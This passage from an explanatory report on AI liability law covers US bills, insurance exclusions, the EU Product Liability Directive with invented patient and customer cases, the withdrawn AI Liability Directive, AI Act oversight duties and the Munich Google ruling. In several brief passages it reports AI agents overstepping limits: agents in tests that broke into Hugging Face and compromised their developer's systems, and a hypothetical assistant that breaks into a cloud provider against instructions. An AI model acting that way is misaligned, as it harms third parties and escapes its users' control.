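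The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of accident Weil has in mind. Porcaro described the known loss of data as "fairly benign" but found it easy to imagine the same thing happening to a more sensitive target. A court using Weil's method would have to estimate how likely that was.

That estimate is the weakest part of the scheme. Experts could easily disagree about whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, which would change the award from $990 million to less than $1 million. The scheme also works only if a smaller accident comes first.

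Existing law is another obstacle. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would award them without requiring either. The Supreme Court has also said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will be constitutional, and this award would be 198 times. Weil has separately supported compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the risk before an accident.

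In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research organisation, Weil expects AI harms to be fairly traceable to particular systems and the people behind them. Some of IMDA's working group thought it nearly impossible for a victim to pinpoint what had gone wrong. Both could be right, because Z can probably find out from its records whose assistant broke in but may never learn whether poor training, Y's software or Alice's instructions caused it. A strong argument for strict liability is that it requires Z to trace the break-in only to the assistant and the people behind it, not to what went wrong.

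### Model developers and the bills in Congress

In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) argued in December that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that develop the models. Alice's case suggests why, since the developer has the most influence over how the assistant behaves but has no dealings with Z and can say that Y chose to give the model a browser. The Future of Life Institute (2026), Aguirre's organisation, published a model bill in July that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. In its summary of the bill, the institute accuses the leading developers of using contracts to push liability onto smaller firms.

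The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would cover more ordinary kinds of harm. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people could sue developers in federal court over unsafe designs and missing warnings. A business that used a system could be liable as the developer if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the system. Developers couldn't use contracts to waive users' rights under the Act, and foreign developers would need a representative in the United States whom victims could sue.

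The Act would help Alice more than the RISE Act, which would protect developers when a professional uses their product. It would also fill some of the gaps for Z, but Z would still have to show that the assistant was defective. Congress was drafting further liability bills in October 2026, when Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wanted lawsuits, rather than new rules, to keep AI safe. Experts warned that existing law might not cover rogue agents. If they are right, relying on lawsuits without changing the law would leave some victims with neither protection nor compensation.

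Opponents say liability will hold back useful products. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that different rules in each state would burden small developers most, and that norms for AI are too new for courts to apply existing injury law. Weil (2025) replies to Frazier in *The Case for AI Liability* and defends liability against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. A single federal statute like the LEAD Act would reduce the burden of differing state rules, although it would still let states pass stricter laws.

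A different objection is that developers receive only part of the benefit they create, which Ramakrishnan considers when comparing negligence with strict liability. Suppose an agent gives its users $10 million of benefits a year, earns its developer $3 million and causes $4 million of harm. Society is $6 million better off, but a developer that pays for all the harm loses $1 million and withdraws the agent. The developer could avoid the loss by raising its prices, since users gain enough to pay more. The objection is stronger for open-source models that are given away, because their developers have no price to raise.

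Opponents also argue that people should answer for how they use a tool. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is sceptical of many liability proposals, but it also questions whether individuals and small businesses with little expertise should bear all the risk, including errors they couldn't have anticipated. A workable division would make users pay for what they told the agent to do and companies pay when it did something else. Alice should pay nothing because she told her assistant to ask first, while someone who told an assistant to get a place in the class by any means necessary should pay a good deal.

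ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) suggests combining approaches. Besides ordinary lawsuits, it considers immunity for companies that accept certain safety rules, and no-fault funds that compensate victims of AI agents. A fund would pay victims quickly, but if every developer contributed the same amount, the fund would give them no reason to build safer agents.

### What insurers and developers have done

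Some insurers have responded by refusing to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI claims from general business policies. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to almost any use of AI. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, names foreseeability and causation as the main difficulties for insurers, which are also the main ones for victims. Insurers can't easily price coverage for an agent's acts without being able to predict how courts will treat them.

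An insurance exclusion makes a business with plenty of money more careful, because it will have to pay for an accident itself. If the business has little money, the victim bears the loss. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on the American market, therefore recommends compulsory cover for certain uses of AI. It also supports strict liability for some harms. Specialist insurers have begun to sell policies for AI errors, and before covering a company they could require it to test its agent or limit what the agent can spend.

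There is little evidence so far that liability has changed how companies design agents. OpenAI announced stricter isolation and more monitoring for its tests in August 2026, nearly three months before California sued. The prospect of lawsuits may have played a part. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that liability gives companies a direct financial reason to build protections. But OpenAI also had other reasons to act, since its agents had compromised some of its own systems and it had its reputation to protect.

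The evidence is a little better for chatbots. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, after several families had sued it over harm to their children. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in August 2025, within days of a similar lawsuit. Regulators and the press were also putting pressure on both companies, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. Both companies were also changing products that people could already buy, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers who could sue.

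## European law: defective software and the duty of human oversight

From 9 December 2026, people in the European Union can claim compensation for injuries from faulty software without proving that its maker was careless. This should make it much easier for a patient injured by a diagnostic program to recover money, but it gives almost no help to a customer whose AI agent empties a bank account.

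The new rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies first sell or put into use after 8 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, though a major update can make an old program count as a new product.

### What makes software defective

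Lawyers disagreed for decades about whether the 1985 directive covered software. The preamble to the new one, the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), settles this by classing apps, operating systems and AI systems as products, whether they run on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Volunteers who publish a free agent are exempt, but a company that builds their agent into a product it sells is liable for it.

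Under EU product liability law, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. It held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the fault was in the advice, not the printed paper. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be harder to classify. Its answer is information, but a software fault may have produced it, and courts will have to decide which matters more.

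A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or the public is entitled to expect. Warnings alone don't make a dangerous product safe. The maker must also allow for foreseeable carelessness, and the preamble gives the example of someone who loses concentration while using a machine. Tesla's defenders stressed that the company had told drivers to stay attentive, but a European court could reply that Tesla should have expected some of them to reach for a phone.

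Under European law, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. California similarly bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but a victim there may still have to prove negligence.

### Updates after the sale

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't do this when the defect comes from software it still controls, including any it can update. The manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a faulty update or by the lack of a security update needed to keep the product safe, though the directive doesn't oblige it to issue updates. A customer who carelessly ignores an available update may receive less compensation, or none.

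Victims generally have ten years from the date of sale to start a case, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial change to the product restarts this period.

AI developers may rely most on a defence for undiscoverable defects. The manufacturer must prove that even the most advanced knowledge available couldn't have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. For software that receives updates, this period can last for years, so a company can't rely only on what researchers knew at release. Countries can remove this defence for some kinds of product.

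### Evidence in the maker's hands

Victims rarely have the records that would show what went wrong. Under the directive, a victim who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can order the company to present complicated material in an understandable form.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any harm typical of such a defect.

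A victim may still be unable to prove the case because the technology is too complex. The court must then presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the victim shows that it is likely. Victims don't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### A patient and a wrong dose

Clara, an invented patient, has a hip replacement in 2027. A program that went on sale that January recommends a dose of blood thinner based on her weight and kidney tests, and her doctor confirms it. She bleeds badly, and her lost earnings and care costs come to €200,000.

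The maker's records show that 2 in every 1,000 similar patients had bled this badly before an update in March, and 5 in 1,000 afterwards. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the update was responsible for three of every five later cases:

(5 − 2) / 5 = 60%

A rise this large is good evidence of a defect, but nobody can tell whether Clara is one of the three. A court that normally requires a high degree of probability might reject her claim. If the court accepts that she faces excessive difficulty, she only has to show that the update is a likely cause. The directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage, but 60 per cent should be enough. She would then receive the full €200,000, unless the maker rebutted the presumption.

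The maker would owe Clara the same amount even if it showed that a careful doctor would have noticed the wrong dose, because a third party's mistake is no defence against the victim. If the court put 30 per cent of the blame on the hospital, the maker would still owe Clara the full amount, but could try to recover €60,000 from the hospital under national law. The American RISE Act would instead protect the developer and leave the loss with the doctor or the patient.

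Clara can also sue the hospital for negligence. If another company supplied a defective component of the program, she can collect full compensation from either that company or the program's maker. If the maker is outside the EU, she can claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU instead of suing the maker abroad.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that software is defective. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, screening with AI missed about one cancer in five. A woman whose cancer was missed would have to show that the software was less safe than the public can expect, and the maker would point out that screening by two radiologists without AI missed more. So even when liability doesn't require fault, a claim can still involve a long argument about how good the software should have been.

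### An agent and an empty bank account

Karl, another invented customer, gives an assistant his bank login and tells it to pay a builder €500. It sends €50,000 to the wrong account. Even if the assistant was plainly defective, Karl can't recover the money under the directive, which covers only some kinds of harm.

| Harm from a defective agent | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
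| It changes a prescription, and the patient falls ill | Yes |
| It overheats a boiler, and the owner's house burns down | Yes |
| It deletes family photographs that have no backup | Yes |
| It deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the data were for work |
| It sends money to the wrong account | No |
| It leaks medical records | No, though data protection law may help |
| It ranks women's job applications lower | No, though discrimination law may help |

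ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, and that its terms of use can't remove its liability to victims. But these rules don't cover lost money. In October the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who gave an agent their login details would bear any losses themselves. Karl could still sue for breach of contract or negligence. EU payment law requires banks to refund many unauthorised payments, but his bank could argue that he had authorised the agent.

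One reason to limit claims for lost money is that a faulty update to a popular payment agent could cause losses for millions of people and businesses, and their claims could bankrupt a company that had injured nobody. But lost money is also the harm that a shopping or banking agent is most likely to cause.

Companies can't claim for their own losses under the directive. When Alice's assistant broke into a cloud provider and caused $500,000 of losses, the victims would probably recover nothing under the directive, because the provider is a company and its customers lost money through a data leak. Hugging Face couldn't use the directive against OpenAI either.

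### Countries without a national law

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania still had only draft bills in June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many states were making no progress.

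People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it into national law. If Clara lived in a country that missed the deadline, she might have to rely on the older national law or sue the state for the delay. National laws should eventually be similar, because countries may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it. But the two firms already see differences emerging in the draft laws and in how the directive is interpreted.

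### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive would have made negligence claims like Karl's easier. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, alongside the new product rules. It would have applied to any harm for which national law already allowed a fault-based claim, including financial loss and discrimination. Companies could have claimed too, and victims could have used it against organisations that used AI as well as those that made it.

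The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have helped victims connect a company's carelessness to what its AI did. If Karl showed that the company had broken a legal duty meant to prevent such losses, and that this had probably affected the assistant's behaviour, the court could have presumed the connection. For a system that wasn't high-risk, the court would first have had to find that the connection was excessively difficult to prove. Karl would still have had to prove the carelessness itself, which would have been hard if the company had tested the assistant well.

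The proposal's preamble distinguished between tools and agents. It described the new presumption as unnecessary when an AI system only gave advice and a person then caused the harm, because the victim could trace the harm to that person. This is reasonable if the person could judge the advice. But when a doctor follows bad advice from a program and couldn't have judged it, the victim can claim against the doctor much more easily than against whoever caused the program to give that advice. The doctor could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

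In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive.

### The dispute over bringing it back

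The Hugging Face break-in revived the argument, and in October 2026 the centrist parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over it in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called withdrawing the directive "a big mistake" and asked for it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a new act that also covers testing and development.

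Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full rulebook, and that parts of it aren't yet in force. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen has also said repeatedly that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Axel Voss, from Kokalari's own political group, was among the members who saw gaps in the law.

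Kokalari has a fair point about timing, since nobody can know how well the AI Act prevents harm until it fully applies. But the Act does little to compensate victims. Regulators can fine a company that breaks it, but the fines don't go to the people who were hurt. In its May 2026 judgment against Google, the Munich regional court noted that the Act lets people complain to a regulator, but that any other claim must be based on existing law (LG München I, 2026).

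Van Sparrentak's comparison with phone chargers is less useful than it seems, because the Product Liability Directive already treats software much like a charger when it injures someone. The remaining gaps are mostly lost money, harm to companies and harm during testing. Reviving the old proposal would help with some of these, but it required proof of fault, so making AI companies liable in the way charger manufacturers are would take a new law.

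### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or an employer.

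| What the overseer needs | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|
| Information | The maker must help the overseer understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
| Competence | The organisation must choose people with suitable skills and training |
| Time | No minimum, though the organisation must provide "necessary support" |
| Power to refuse | The overseer must be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system, and must have the authority to do so |

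These duties largely match the conditions for holding someone responsible, but they do not explicitly require that the person have enough time. A bank could give a trained clerk ninety seconds for each loan application and argue that it had followed the rules. A regulator would have to decide whether ninety seconds meets the requirement to provide necessary support.

Article 14 names automation bias and requires that a system's design enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, particularly when it gives recommendations. This is a modest requirement. Many doctors in the Pakistani trial accepted wrong diagnoses even though they had learned how to evaluate AI output. A company might satisfy a lenient regulator with an on-screen warning, and Green's objection that oversight rules can make bad tools look safe would then apply. Counting how many planted errors the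 overseers catch would provide much better evidence that oversight works.

The Act is stricter about software that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities where this requirement would be disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. Other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into products that have their own safety rules, have until August 2028. The delay didn't change the oversight duties.

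Under the new liability rules, a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective. A design that made human oversight impossible would probably break Article 14 of the AI Act, but victims can't use that article in this way for almost the whole first year of the new liability rules.

### When a credit score is a decision

European data protection law already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. A company can make them only in certain cases, such as with the person's explicit consent, and the person can normally ask for human intervention and challenge the result. A company might avoid these rules by calling its software a tool and leaving the final decision to somebody else.

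A bank refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the applicant's credit score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information to banks, which made their own decisions.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected this defence. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

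Without this ruling, the applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either company. The bank made the formal decision but couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, said it had decided nothing. The ruling gives the applicant rights against the company that has the information. In February 2025, in a case about another credit agency, the same court held that people must receive an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

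SCHUFA's score is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, since it only displays a number, but the court looked at how lenders used it. If a bank receives 200 applications with low scores and refuses 198, its clerks are adding very little, whereas if they approve 60 after reading the files, the score is closer to ordinary advice. The Dane County judge, who often chose a signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail, was plainly not just passing on the recommendation.

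The court didn't say how much reliance is too much. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that clerks rely too much on the score, because a careful clerk will often agree with an accurate one. The legal status of SCHUFA's score now depends partly on how its customers use it. SCHUFA could ask banks to confirm that their staff make the decisions, but banks could easily promise this, and the promise would be hard to check.

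### Google's summaries and the duty to check

Google's defence in a Munich case relied on ordinary readers, rather than professionals such as a bank's lending staff, to check its AI search summaries. The judgment, dated 28 May 2026, concerned two related publishers in the city. When someone typed the name of their online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary then said that the business was known for dubious practices, described subscription traps, and linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with.

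The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers. The publishers complained to Google on 2 February. Google told them to use an online form, and three weeks later it asked for more information.

German law normally makes a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after somebody reports an obvious violation. The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) held that the summaries were different because they were Google's own statements. The software had organised the material in its own way and produced claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google was responsible for the result because it had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms.

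Google argued that readers could follow the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court accepted that readers could check, but whoever makes a false statement isn't normally excused because others could disprove it. A newspaper can be liable for a misleading headline even if the article corrects it. Like a headline, the summary made sense by itself and gave readers no reason to look further.

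The court also objected to Google's argument because the summaries would lose much of their value if readers had to check every link. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10 per cent of them, so a reader would have to check every summary to catch the wrong ones. The court thought Google could compare each summary with its sources automatically, and Google hadn't shown that liability would make AI search unworkable.

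The ruling was an interim order to stop repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not award damages. Google says its summaries are designed to reflect what is already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Nieuws.nl reported in June that Google planned to appeal, in *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026). Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reasoned similarly, and that the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

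The Munich judgment protects people and companies that a summary describes falsely. Someone injured by following a bad health tip in a summary would need a different claim, and would have to persuade a court that the tip differed from the horseradish column in more than its digital form.
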